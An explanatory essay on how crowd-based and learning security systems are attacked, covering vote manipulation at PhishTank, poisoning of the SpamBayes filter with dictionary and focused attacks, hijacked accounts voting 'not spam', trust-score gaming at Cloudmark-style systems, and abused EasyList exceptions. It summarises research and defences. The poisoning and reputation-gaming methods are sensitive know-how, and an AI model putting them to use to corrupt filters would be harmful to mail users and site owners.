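A careful person who makes one mistake in a hundred scores 99%. If the site trusts everyone above 95%, it trusts both this person and the attacker. The attacker can then vote to clear her own phishing sites. Even if each of those votes counts as an error, she can cast 21 of them before her score drops below 95%. If her side wins a vote, the false verdict counts as a correct answer and her score goes up.

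The blind votes help PhishTank list other criminals' sites, but a phisher has no reason to protect competitors. An attacker who wanted to contribute nothing useful could vote only on rock-phish duplicates, which a program could recognise by their format.

Averaging each voter's accuracy on phishing sites with their accuracy on harmless ones would expose the blind voter. She is right about every phishing site and wrong about every harmless one, so she would score 50%, no better than tossing a coin. But only about 30 of every 1,000 submissions were harmless, so an honest newcomer would have to judge hundreds of addresses before the score meant much. Reputation systems for people who report spam have the same problem with easily earned credit.

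### Three attacks and the available defences

Moore and Clayton anticipated three attacks: reporting legitimate sites as phishing, voting to confirm those reports, and voting to clear phishing sites. Someone protecting her own phishing sites would need only the third, and would use it sparingly. Someone trying to discredit PhishTank would combine the first two. Moore and Clayton didn't identify a rigged vote, but they had reason to expect one, because attackers had recently tried to disrupt several anti-phishing websites by flooding them with traffic.

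The obvious defences have serious drawbacks. A cap on votes per account would mostly restrict the moderators, and an attacker could avoid it by opening more accounts. A ban after a fixed number of errors would penalise the most useful contributors, since the top submitter also had the most rejected submissions (578). A ban based on the error rate is fairer, but attackers can keep their rate low by adding easy correct votes. It would also drive away many beginners. A limit of 5% rejected submissions would have excluded 1,343 submitters, or 44% of the total.

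The researchers' best suggestion for responding to a suspected attack was to count only moderators' votes for a while. Moderators already did most of the voting, so PhishTank would have lost little capacity. But this would have suspended the open participation the project was founded on, and it wouldn't have helped if the attacker was a moderator.

They draw three lessons from these difficulties for other crowd-based security systems. Designers should check how unevenly people participate, because a system can depend on a handful of users, and a hostile account can go unnoticed among equally active honest ones. They should avoid questions with predictable answers, which let a program earn a good record. They should also avoid asking people to judge the same thing repeatedly, which wastes effort and gives attackers more easy votes. A rule requiring agreement across opposing camps would be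 difficult to apply here, because 97% of PhishTank's decisions were unanimous and there were no obvious camps.

### PhishTank since 2007

PhishTank is still running. The phishing tracker Phishunt, on its page *PhishTank*, listed addresses from the feed with a first-seen date of November 20, 2026. Talos plans to rewrite the whole system but has set no date.

The delay has varied greatly. The figures below come from PhishTank's monthly pages *Stats › July 2012* (2012) and *Stats › May 2017* (2017), and from those for June 2015, February 2016 and January 2017. The last column also shows the accuracy an account would have achieved by always voting "phish".

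| Month | Addresses submitted | Verdicts | Median wait | Share of verdicts that were "phish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 31,850 | 24,944 | 2 h 13 min | 90.5% |
| June 2015 | 56,956 | 32,277 | 14 h 20 min | 99.4% |
| February 2016 | 65,195 | 13,745 | 212 h 26 min | 94.1% |
| January 2017 | 64,612 | 6,002 | 838 h 59 min | 93.2% |
| May 2017 | 58,556 | 6,178 | 13 h 28 min | 99.1% |

In January 2017 the median wait was almost five weeks. This looks like the backlog that Moore and Clayton had feared, though PhishTank's figures don't establish the cause. Verdicts also fell to about a tenth of submissions. PhishTank notes that many sites are already offline when someone reports them, and nobody can vote on an offline site.

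By 2021 the wait for a verdict had become short. Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter*, followed 1,000 new submissions. Voters reached a verdict on 724, in a median of about 11 minutes. They left 276 undecided, and at least 119 of those were phishing sites.

Saha Roy and colleagues also reported a false-positive rate of 20.5% for PhishTank submissions before voting, far above any rate in the 2007 study. Voters had correctly rejected 85 of the 205 harmless addresses and hadn't decided on the other 120. The result is therefore a warning to anyone who uses unverified reports, but it doesn't show that the voters had become less accurate.

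A phishing site may be online for hours before anyone reports it, so even a fast vote can come late. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) found that PhishTank covered 17.4% of phishing sites on their own domains, with a median response time of two and a half hours. Google's blocklist, Safe Browsing, covered 74.2%, with a median of 51 minutes. For sites on free hosting services, PhishTank's coverage fell to about 4% and Google's to 18%. The gap between the volunteers' list and a commercial one was wider than in 2007.

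Research on other crowds supports some of the older findings. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) studied employees who reported suspicious emails and found that most of those who were always wrong had reported only once. Experience made less difference there than at PhishTank, as the most active employees were only about 5% more accurate than the rest. *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security* (Chia and Knapskog, 2012) examined Web of Trust, a service where users rated websites. Participation was skewed there too, but the service had added safeguards against abuse. It identified more bad domains than three automated services did, so a security list that depends on users evidently need not have poor coverage.

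*PhishChain* (Edirimannage, Nabeel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a public, tamper-resistant record of every vote, which would prevent PhishTank's silent reversals. The system weights voters by a ranking based on the order in which people vote on the same addresses. In a test on 12,000 PhishTank addresses, half of them phishing, it was right 95% of the time, slightly more often than two established methods. The design assumes that nobody tries to manipulate the ranking, so the test doesn't measure how well it would withstand the attacks Moore and Clayton described.

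Voting at PhishTank has become far more concentrated. Between two sets of running totals, the number of votes cast since the site's launch rose from 25.9 million to 27.9 million, and four accounts cast 95% of the new votes. Each cast about 488,500, and the four numbers differ by fewer than 200. The three most active voters in the site's history cast 39 votes combined over the same period. PhishTank confirmed some 471,000 phishing sites in that time, so the four accounts probably voted on nearly every address that received a verdict.

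Such similar numbers suggest automation or a coordinated team. Either may well be Cisco's own, although the totals don't identify the accounts' owners. If one program or team controls all four accounts, their agreement reflects only one opinion. Outsiders would struggle to outvote them, but an error in the program or a thief with the accounts' passwords could produce false verdicts on a large scale.

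Only 16 new accounts appeared between the two sets of totals. This fits a report that registration was closed, which a web manager, RussellDymond, posted on Cisco's user forum in *Does Cisco own PhishTank?* Attackers had compromised an Australian training college's website in March 2023, and he had restored it from a clean backup the same day, but PhishTank still listed it about ten months later. PhishTank's FAQ says it takes reports of false positives seriously, but he couldn't open the account required to file one, and Talos didn't answer his four requests. Closed registration stops an attacker from creating hundreds of new voters, but it also leaves the owner of a wrongly listed site without the normal way to object.

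## Spam filters that learn from mail and from users' votes

When a spam filter learns from examples, a misleading one can change how it treats future messages, whereas a wrong verdict by PhishTank's voters affects only the address they judged. An attacker can supply misleading examples just by sending spam. Some mail providers also train their filters on users' clicks of the "spam" and "not spam" buttons, and spammers have used hijacked accounts to click them.

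### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes is a free spam filter that learns from a collection of spam and a collection of wanted mail. It counts how many messages in each collection contain a given word, then calculates how strongly that word indicates spam. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) explains this calculation and examines how an attacker can corrupt it.

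Suppose the filter has learned from *S* spam messages and *H* wanted ones, and that *S*(*w*) and *H*(*w*) of these contain the word *w*. The word's raw spam score is

*P*(*w*) = *H* · *S*(*w*) / (*H* · *S*(*w*) + *S* · *H*(*w*))

A word that appears only in wanted mail scores 0, and one that appears only in spam scores 1. A word that appears in the same share of both collections scores 0.5, even if one collection is much larger than the other.

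Say the word "meeting" appears in 200 of 1,000 wanted messages and 2 of 1,000 spam messages. Its score is

1,000 × 2 / (1,000 × 2 + 1,000 × 200) = 2,000 / 202,000 ≈ 0.01

An attacker then sends 100 spam messages that contain "meeting", and the filter learns them as spam. The spam collection has grown to 1,100 messages, and 102 of them contain the word:

1,000 × 102 / (1,000 × 102 + 1,100 × 200) = 102,000 / 322,000 ≈ 0.32

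The word still suggests wanted mail, but much more weakly. The attacker would need 248 planted messages to push its score past 0.5.

SpamBayes adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen by pulling them towards a default value *x*:

*f*(*w*) = (*k* · *x* + *N*(*w*) · *P*(*w*)) / (*k* + *N*(*w*))

Here *N*(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *k* sets the strength of the pull. With *k* = 1 and *x* = 0.5, values chosen for illustration, the adjustment barely changes the score of "meeting", which appears in hundreds of messages. The scores of rare words change far more under attack. The name of a small supplier that appears in one wanted message and no spam starts with a score of 0.25. After 100 planted messages its score is 0.98, because only one wanted message offsets them.

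To judge a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, leaving out any between 0.4 and 0.6. For *n* such words it calculates

*A* = 1 − *F*(−2 Σ ln *f*(*w*))

*B* = 1 − *F*(−2 Σ ln(1 − *f*(*w*)))

where *F* is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, a standard tool for combining separate pieces of evidence. *A* is close to 1 when the words look like spam, and *B* is close to 1 when they look like wanted mail. The message's score is (1 + *A* − *B*) / 2. By default, SpamBayes accepts a message that scores up to 0.15, treats anything above 0.9 as spam and labels the rest "unsure".

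A short message with five significant words that each score 0.01 has a total score near 0. If an attack raises each word's score to 0.32, the total rises to about 0.19 and the filter labels the message "unsure". Some mail programs move unsure messages to a separate folder, and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider labeling wanted mail unsure nearly as bad as a false positive, since a filter that labels everything unsure saves its user no time.

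### Poisoning a filter with correctly labelled spam

The planted messages in this attack really are spam, so the attack works even when employees correctly sort them into the spam collection. Nelson and colleagues assume that a company retrains its filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over its headers, the technical lines that record where it came from.

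The attacker may want the filter to block so much wanted mail that its users switch it off and see all the spam. The researchers tested this with a "dictionary attack". They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 real messages, half of them spam, and added messages that each contained a large vocabulary. One version used a dictionary of 98,568 English words, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training mail, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of wanted mail. It did more damage than the dictionary version because it included slang and common misspellings. Both versions had little effect on the filtering of spam.

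The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because each planted message was huge. Just 204 of them, about 2% of the messages, contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker had written about 86% of the text the filter learned from. A limit on message length would have stopped this version, though the researchers expect attackers could adapt to such checks.

A focused attack aims to block one expected message. A contractor could send a client spam containing the names of rival companies, their products and their staff, so that the client's filter later hides the rivals' bids. Each of five test runs used an inbox of 5,000 messages and targeted 20 wanted messages. After 300 attack messages that included 30% of a target's words, the filter no longer accepted 60% of the targets. An attacker who knew nearly all the words could keep a target out of the inbox about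 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words, the rate was 32%.

Guessing a minority of the words was enough because those words became much more suspicious, while the rest became only slightly less so, too little to offset the damage. The rest became less suspicious because the planted messages enlarged the spam collection without containing them. Messages written from a template are especially exposed because an attacker can predict most of their wording. *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, by Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, considers how someone could manipulate online elections through spam filters.

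BogoFilter and one part of SpamAssassin used much the same learning method. SpamAssassin combined it with other checks, so the same attack might have done less harm there. Nelson and colleagues also cite Chung and Mok's earlier attack on Autograph, a system that monitored suspicious machines and wrote rules to block computer worms. An attacking machine first behaved badly enough for Autograph to treat it as suspicious, then sent traffic that resembled ordinary use. Autograph then wrote rules that blocked ordinary traffic.

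These were all laboratory results. Mason (2008), who created SpamAssassin, forwarded the study to the SpamBayes mailing list. He hadn't seen spammers use such attacks, but he suggested adding one of the proposed defences anyway.

### Rejecting examples that make the filter worse

That defence is called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It tests each new message before the filter learns from it, in four steps:

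1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing collection to train on, and another 50 to test on.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and a second on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with fresh samples until there are five results, and reject the new message if the average harm is too great.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. It rejected every attack message and no ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of wanted messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while the most harmful ordinary spam reduced it by 4.4. Any threshold between those two values would have separated the attack messages from the ordinary spam perfectly.

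This was a small, preliminary test, and the gap between attack messages and ordinary spam is narrower than the perfect result suggests. About half of the 50 test messages were wanted mail, and even ordinary spam could stop the filter from classifying roughly a sixth of those correctly. An attack message with a smaller vocabulary would presumably do less harm and might fall below the threshold. The researchers mention that an attacker could choose such a vocabulary, but their account of the RONI test doesn't report results by vocabulary size.

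RONI failed against focused attacks because their harm appears only when the target message arrives, and the test sample contains no such message. A company that knew which kinds of mail an attacker might want to block could add typical examples, such as bids or invoices, to the sample. That would probably help with predictable targets, but the defender would have to guess them as accurately as the attacker does.

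The method also measures a new message against mail the filter has already accepted. If earlier attacks have corrupted that mail, the comparison starts from a filter that is already making errors. Testing each candidate message requires further training. This takes little computation for SpamBayes, which only has to update its word counts, but would take a great deal for a classifier that needs hours to train.

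The researchers' other defence leaves the attack messages in and moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and wanted mail, so the messages may keep the same order even when their scores change. The method trains a filter on half of the mail, scores the other half and sets new thresholds where they best separate the two kinds. In a preliminary test, the filter never classified wanted mail as spam and was unsure about only a moderate amount of it. But it became unsure about almost all the spam, even when the attacker controlled just 1% of the messages, so users would still have had to sort out the spam themselves.

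### Hijacked accounts that vote "not spam"

Where a mail provider counts users' votes, a spammer has a more direct way to get his own mail through. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied this method in *Spam or ham?* (2011), using four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. Spammers had taken over many users' accounts and used bots (automated programs) to vote "not spam" on spam the accounts received. The researchers call this a vote gaming attack.

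The false votes led the filter to treat spam as legitimate. Providers also use votes to learn which IP addresses send spam, so the false votes let spammers keep using their addresses for longer. False evidence had the opposite effect on email blocklists, where it got innocent servers listed.

"Not spam" votes are a particularly good target because honest users cast so few of them, which leaves bots with much less competition than when they vote to condemn a message. In a sample from another study of a large email provider, users sent about 1.5 million "spam" reports and 30,000 "not spam" reports a day, a ratio of 50 to 1. People see the spam in their inboxes but have to open the spam folder to find a mistake there.

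A single hijacked account is hard to recognise by its votes because people disagree about what spam is. Ramachandran and colleagues instead used clustering, which groups accounts by how similarly they behave. In his dissertation, *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, Ramachandran (2011) argues that such methods work because a bot can't act independently of the others in its network. A spammer can easily change the wording of a message, but running thousands of accounts without leaving signs of coordination is harder.

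The method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. The researchers found it nearly 10 times as effective as existing clustering methods. Providers used those methods to find hijacked accounts that sent spam, so their weak performance on votes is unsurprising.

A false positive rate of 0.17% is low, but if it has its usual meaning, the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would flag 170,000 of them. How the provider responds to a flag matters as much as the rate, because locking an account would cut off an innocent person's mail, while ignoring its votes would do the owner almost no harm. Honest users can also cast similar votes because they are confused, as probably happened at PhishTank.

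### Attempts to skew Gmail's filter

Google built users' votes into Gmail early on. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor and Fingal, 2007) describes how Gmail kept statistics on the spam and wanted mail from each source, such as an IP address or a domain. Gmail sorted the mail partly by automatic classification and partly by users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". A false vote could therefore count for or against a sender as well as a message.

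Taylor and Fingal call spam filtering a success for machine learning and cite how rarely users feel the need to check their spam folders. This is reasonable evidence that users are satisfied, but weaker evidence that few wanted messages end up in those folders. People who never check the folder don't notice what they have missed, so they don't correct the filter. If an attack made Gmail send one company's newsletters to spam, few recipients might ever mark them as not spam.

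By 2018, Google was reporting data poisoning in practice. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led Google's research on abuse, named model skewing as the most common kind. In model skewing, the attacker supplies training data meant to shift the classifier's boundary between good and bad in the attacker's favour. Spammers had tried this on Gmail's classifier. His account and the study of vote gaming partly answer the doubt Mason raised in 2008, because they show that real attackers do try to corrupt what a spam filter learns. However, the vote gamers wanted to let spam through, whereas Nelson and colleagues' attacks blocked wanted mail.

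### How Cloudmark decides whom to trust

Some spam filters give more weight to people who have been right before, as PhishTank does. Vipul Ved Prakash released the open-source filter Vipul's Razor in 1998 and co-founded the security company Cloudmark in 2001 to develop the idea. He and Adam O'Donnell described the system in *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems* (ACM Queue, 2005).

When a user reports a message, Cloudmark's software reduces it to several fingerprints, which are codes of 14 to 20 bytes. Slightly altered copies of the same spam should produce the same code, so one report covers all of them. The user's software sends the fingerprints to a nomination server, where they stay until several trusted users have reported the same message. The fingerprints then move to a catalogue, and every user's software blocks mail that matches it.

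Cloudmark's undated white paper *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* explains how users become trusted. The system began with a few hand-picked, highly trusted users, and everyone else starts with zero trust. When highly trusted users confirm a fingerprint as spam, the system gives a small reward to one of the first people who reported it. Users who often report correctly and early eventually become trusted and help decide who else does. Users who disagree with the trusted majority lose trust, and the penalties are larger than the rewards.

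"Spam" reports raise the system's confidence that a message is spam, and "not spam" reports lower it, with each report weighted by how trusted the reporter is. If trusted users' objections lower the confidence in a fingerprint below the required level, the system immediately removes it from the catalogue. Cloudmark says such a correction takes seconds, but the correction depends on trusted users receiving the message and noticing the mistake.

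Soon after launch, Cloudmark noticed that some fingerprints kept moving in and out of the catalogue. Most belonged to newsletters and mass mailings that some people wanted and others didn't. The company changed the system to detect this pattern and mark the fingerprint as contested. The software then ignores the community's verdict and uses other criteria, which can differ from user to user. This is a sensible way to handle real disagreement, but it may also make attacks easier, because attackers can get a message past the catalogue without winning a vote if they can make its fingerprint look contested.

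Cloudmark reports that attackers most often try to unblock their mailings before sending them to the public. Its main defence is to ignore votes from untrusted accounts. To gain trust, a spammer must spend a long time helping to block other people's spam. Cloudmark expects the majority to overrule a few such accounts, which would then quickly lose their trusted status.

The argument is plausible if a spammer controls only a few accounts, but Cloudmark offers no measurements to support it. It also doesn't cover a spammer who controls a large share of the trusted accounts. If those accounts are the majority, honest users who disagree with them will lose trust. The white paper's claim that a larger pool of trusted users makes the system harder to attack assumes that most newcomers are honest.

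### The arithmetic of earning and losing trust

Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009) published a similar system in full in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, partly because Cloudmark had released few details of its own. Each user has a trust score *t* between 0 and 1. A correct early report raises it, and a vote of "not spam" on a message that the community considers spam lowers it:

*t*(new) = *t* + α(1 − *t*) after a correct report

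*t*(new) = *t* − β*t* after a wrong one

The operator sets α and β to values between 0 and 1. Users gain trust slowly if α is low and lose it quickly if β is high. The system rewards a user at most once per period, such as a day, but penalizes every wrong vote.

A new user who earns a reward every day for *n* days has a score of 1 − (1 − α)^*n*. If α is 0.1 and the system trusts users above 0.9, a new user needs at least 22 days to become trusted. With β at 0.9, one wrong vote then reduces the score from 0.90 to 0.09. The user needs another 21 days of rewards to regain trust, so building up trust for a single false vote would be inefficient for a spammer.

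With looser settings, the same strategy carries little penalty. In their tests on real reports, Zheleva and colleagues used α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and a trust threshold of 0.3. A new user could pass that threshold in two days and would have a score of 0.97 after ten good days. One wrong vote would halve the score to 0.49, which is still enough to be trusted. A second would lower it to 0.24, but a single correct report would then raise it to 0.47, above the threshold again. The researchers chose these settings for data in which they assumed that nobody was trying to cheat, and did not propose them for a system under attack.

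A message counts as spam once the combined trust of the people who reported it passes another threshold. If that threshold is θ(spam) and each attacking account has only the minimum trust, θ(trust), the attacker needs at least

*m* = θ(spam) / θ(trust)

accounts. In the real-data tests, θ(spam) was 0.2% of the number of trusted users. With 34,803 trusted users, the largest group in the study, the threshold would be about 69.6. An attacker would need 233 accounts that had barely qualified, or 70 that had each built up almost full trust. This is a serious obstacle for someone who creates accounts by hand but not for anyone with access to hijacked accounts in the numbers that Ramachandran and colleagues found.

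### What the trusted reporters caught

Zheleva and colleagues tested the system offline on 30 days of reports from a large email provider. All the messages had passed the provider's existing filter, so each one the system recognised was an improvement on that filter. One group of 2,089 trusted users grew to 2,558 in 20 days. Groups like this reported an average of 13% of the known spam that had got through. When the researchers combined groups from 20 different days into the set of 34,803 users, the figure rose to 43.8%.

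That higher figure applies only if one report from a trusted user is enough to mark a message as spam. When the researchers required several reports, coverage dropped sharply, because most people report spam on only a few days a month. An operator must therefore choose between catching more spam and making it harder for one dishonest or careless person to block a message. Recruiting more trusted users eases this tradeoff, but loosening the standards for trust also lets in more attackers.

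Trusted users sent 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the spam, compared with 83.5% for everyone else. They were faster partly because the system rewarded early reporting when choosing whom to trust. This suits the system's purpose, since an early report protects users who haven't yet received the message.

The study couldn't measure how often the system would block wanted mail, because the provider's data included messages that an expert had labelled as spam but no reliable set of wanted mail. The threshold of 0.2% was a cautious choice meant to keep the risk below 1%. The results are therefore much more informative about blind spots than about overblocking.

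### Saving up trust and spending it

To study attackers, the researchers simulated 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The malicious users were unusually active and made up half of those who reported on a given day. They reported spam correctly 30% of the time and voted to clear it 70% of the time. Honest users were right 80% of the time. The table shows which users ended up trusted at a threshold of 0.9.

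| α (gain) | β (loss) | Malicious share of trusted users | Honest users who became trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |

Making trust slow to gain and quick to lose kept the attackers out, but it also excluded 22% of the honest users. These users sometimes made mistakes, and losing them would reduce the system's coverage. The second row is the safest choice against an attacker who votes dishonestly most of the time, but few intelligent attackers would do that before they had gained any trust.

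The researchers therefore increased the share of correct reports that malicious users made. As their accuracy rose, more of these users became trusted, even at the strictest settings. No choice of α and β can separate a malicious user who always votes correctly from an honest one. When all the malicious users always voted correctly, they still made up less than 20% of the trusted group, roughly in line with their share of accounts. Zheleva and colleagues conclude that the damage stays within reasonable limits unless attackers own most of the provider's accounts.

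An attacker may be able to earn trust for several accounts by sending out a batch of his own spam and being the first to report it, losing only that one mailing. The researchers recognised this danger and suggested rewarding a random selection of the first reporters, so that being first wouldn't guarantee a reward. In their tests on real data, they used the simpler rule of rewarding the first reporter.

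Zheleva and colleagues limited what an attacker could do with this trust. Their filter doesn't use "not spam" votes to clear messages, so the vote gaming that Ramachandran and colleagues observed would have had no direct effect. Trusted attackers could still stop reporting. If they made up most of the trusted group, the remaining honest users might never reach the threshold for condemning a message, and the system would stop catching spam, though the provider's ordinary filter would still work. An operator could lower the threshold, but attackers would then need fewer accounts to condemn an innocent message.

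The design protects less against false spam reports than against false "not spam" votes. It penalises only people who vote "not spam" on something the community considers spam, so someone who reports wanted mail as spam loses nothing. If enough trusted accounts do this together, the system accepts their verdict, may reward them and then penalises honest users who object. The paper acknowledges that the system could wrongly punish these users and suggests limiting the time in which penalties apply.

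They consider the danger small for personal mail, because an attacker would have to report a nearly identical message. Newsletters and other mass mailings are easier targets, since anyone can subscribe and receive the same text. Users can protect newsletters by adding the senders to a personal list of approved addresses, and operators can reduce their trust in accounts that report messages known to be legitimate. The paper also argues that false reports would only annoy the operators and wouldn't help a spammer deliver his mail. But a company trying to silence a competitor would have a different motive, as in the example of the rival bids.

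Waiting periods for new users offer little protection against hijacked accounts. If the owner has reported spam honestly for years, a thief can exploit the account's earned trust on the first day. The owner then receives the penalties, but never sees the score and may not know that anyone else has been voting.

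## EasyList: bad rules, abandoned exceptions and rules with too much power

An ad blocker's filter list is much easier to inspect than a spam filter that learns. Anyone can read the rules in EasyList, the most widely used such list, and look up who added each one and when. Only a handful of people can change the list. Even so, some errors have lasted for years, because the list contains tens of thousands of rules and its maintainers can't test each one on the whole web.

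Rick Petnel founded EasyList in 2005 to accompany the Adblock browser extension. *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 173 million active devices were using EasyList in January 2019. Google Chrome also used patterns based on EasyList to block ads on sites that failed an industry standard, so a bad rule could affect people who had never installed an ad blocker.

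### From a report to a published rule

According to EasyList's *Overview*, four people maintain the list under the names Fanboy, MonztA, Khrin and Yuki2718. Users report missed ads and broken websites on GitHub, in a forum or by email. In the README, the maintainers ask for a report rather than a finished change, partly because they have to look at the website anyway. This is a valuable safeguard because a user's complaint only gives a maintainer a reason to visit the site, whereas at SpamCop it directly raises the sender's score.

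According to EasyList's *Development*, committed forum members receive contributor status and access to a private section, where participants discuss difficult domains and decide policy. Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2020) found in *Who Filters the Filters* that the forum had more than 6,000 members, but that the five most active contributors had made 77% of all changes to the list.

*Blocked or Broken?*, by Smith, Snyder and colleagues (2022), describes how a maintainer typically works. She notices a tracking script on a site, writes a rule to block it, reloads the site to check that it still works, and publishes the rule. Her note on the change begins with "A:" if the rule blocks something new, or "P:" if it fixes a site the list had broken. The note also names a page where others can see the effect.

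Ad blockers then download the new version. An "Expires" line near the top of a list sets how often they do this, according to *Create a Filter List* by eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus. EasyList used to set this interval to four days, but the version for Adblock Plus later changed to one day.

### How to read a blocking rule and an exception

Smith and colleagues reproduce a change in which a maintainer found an ad server on a website and added this blocking rule:

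`||sfzover.com^`

The two vertical bars mean the address must belong to sfzover.com or one of its subdomains, such as ads.sfzover.com. The caret marks the end of the domain name, so the rule doesn't match a longer name such as sfzover.com.example. The rule isn't limited to particular websites, so it blocks the server on all of them.

In January 2014, EasyList gained this exception rule:

`@@||redtube.com*/adframe.js`

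The two @ signs make it an exception. The vertical bars again introduce a domain, here a pornography site's. The asterisk stands for text of any length. The last part names the kind of file that websites load to check whether a visitor is blocking ads. The rule lets through any address that has "redtube.com" at the start of the domain or after a dot in it, and "/adframe.js" somewhere later. The rule has no caret after ".com", which advertisers later exploited.

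Exceptions can be much narrower. EasyPrivacy, a companion list against tracking, has one for a Russian site whose script shared its file name with a popular tracking script:

`@@||mealty.ru/js/ga_events.js$~third-party`

This rule names a single file. The dollar sign introduces a condition, and "~third-party" limits the exception to requests from mealty.ru's own pages.

### Nine years of overblocking

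Alrizah and colleagues studied EasyList's history from November 2009 to December 2018. In that time, 27 editors added 534,020 rules and removed 448,479, some of them more than once, and the list grew from 3,250 rules to more than 73,000. The researchers also collected 23,240 report threads from the forum, 17,968 about missed ads and 5,272 about overblocking.

To find out how long overblocking lasted, the researchers compared the version of the list that fixed each error with the version just before it. Anything on the page that only the older version blocked was a false positive. They then used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to find when the rule and the harmless content first existed together. They managed to recreate 570 errors.

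More than half of the errors had lasted over a month before anyone reported them, and only about 15% had lasted less than a day. Errors lasted longest on websites with too few visitors to appear in a popularity ranking. Once someone reported overblocking, the editors published a fix in an average of 2.09 days. Most of the harm therefore occurred before the report, and faster editors could have prevented little of it. The study couldn't include errors that nobody reported.

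The researchers blamed EasyList if a site already had the content when the editors wrote the rule, and blamed the site's designers if they chose a name that an existing rule matched.

| Who caused the error | Part of a page hidden | Request blocked | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyList's editors | 30.9% | 35.6% | 66.5% |
| The website's designers | 6.7% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

Most of the editors' errors came from rules that were too broad. Of the faulty rules that blocked requests, 68% matched an address fragment, which can appear on unrelated sites.

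On the 500 most popular sites, designers caused more of the errors than EasyList did. But a designer who uses the word "advert" in a file name may not know that a public list blocks it.

When a rule breaks a site, the owner has to persuade the maintainers to fix it or else change the site. Digiday's *'Just four dudes'* describes how an EasyList rule hid Autotrader UK's car listings from visitors. Avoiding the rule would have meant changing hundreds of thousands of pages, so the company asked EasyList for an exception. One of the list's authors wanted the company to change its code instead, and the dispute took nearly a week to resolve. EasyList had also recently broken the buy buttons on a shopping site and the video player on Animal Planet's site, although the maintainers fixed most such problems quickly.

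The maintainers have since kept a firm policy on complaints. As of August 2026, they ask complainants in the README to identify the rule and explain why it shouldn't apply. They don't remove a rule on a company's word, because the company can change its mind later. They don't promise quick decisions, and they ignore people who keep arguing. This protects them against pressure like the demand AdGuard received from a dubious complainant to block archive.today. It also makes it harder for an innocent site to get a wrong decision changed.

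Smith and colleagues tried to find errors before users do by training a classifier to predict which rules will break a site. A maintainer who blocks a script on one site can check that site, but a rule that blocks the script everywhere may break sites she has never seen. The researchers took their examples from EasyList's own history, reversing the "P:" changes to get rules known to break a page and using the "A:" changes to get rules that had worked. They opened each page with and without the rule in a browser that recorded everything the page did, then trained the classifier on the differences.

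The classifier had an AUC of 0.88, meaning that it rates a randomly chosen harmful change as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one 88% of the time. This is accurate enough to help a maintainer decide what to check by hand, but the classifier would make many mistakes if it approved rules alone. It also needs a page to test, so someone still has to choose which pages to try for a broad rule.

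### When reports mislead the editors

Visitors' reports are valuable, but many are wrong. Alrizah and colleagues identified 3,750 reports of missed ads that the editors had rejected or that were plainly unsuitable. About 63% lacked necessary details. Another 8% came from people whose computers had adware, malicious software that inserted ads into the pages they visited. These people saw real ads and blamed EasyList in good faith, but no rule for the website could have solved their problem.

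Unregistered users sent a third of the overblocking reports that the researchers could match to a fix. Editors acted on unregistered users' reports of missed ads in an average of 1.8 days, compared with 5.3 days for reports from veteran members. The researchers worried that acting quickly on anonymous reports might be risky. The faster response may be because these reports are simpler to handle. Editors can also visit the site before they change anything, but this check is weaker if the site's owner wants to deceive them, because the owner controls what they see.

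Some site owners staged overblocking by tying their ads to harmless parts of the page, so that blocking the ads also made those parts disappear. To a visitor, this looked like a fault in EasyList. An editor who believed it was one might add an exception that let the ads through.

### Exceptions that advertisers took over

An exception can become dangerous without anyone editing it. In November 2010, EasyList exempted shackvideo.com. The domain's registration ended in May 2016, and a website then used the abandoned name to deliver ads. EasyList's editors noticed in January 2017 and deleted the exception. The rule was harmless when they added it, so even a careful review in 2010 wouldn't have prevented the abuse. Someone would have had to check later whether the domain still belonged to the same owner.

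Alrizah and colleagues found that the editors did look for dead exceptions, removing 353 exempted domains in 82 clean-ups over nine years. But the editors worked by hand, and EasyList had no system for tracking what happened to the domains. Automatic checks for expired registrations would probably have revealed the problem with shackvideo.com sooner.

The exception for redtube.com failed because it was worded too loosely. Alrizah and colleagues found an ad on jpost.com, the website of the *Jerusalem Post*, whose address began with redtube.com.umamdmo.com and had "/adframe.js" towards the end. The right-hand end of a domain shows who owns it, so this one belonged to the owner of umamdmo.com, who had put "redtube.com" in front. The ad blocker let the ad through because its address contained both parts the rule required. A caret after ".com" in the rule would have prevented the match, because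 a dot doesn't count as the end of a domain name.

EasyList's editors discovered the abuse in November 2016, 34 months after the exception appeared. The study doesn't report when the abuse began, so advertisers may have exploited the exception for only part of that time. It also doesn't establish whether the newspaper or one of its advertising suppliers chose the address.

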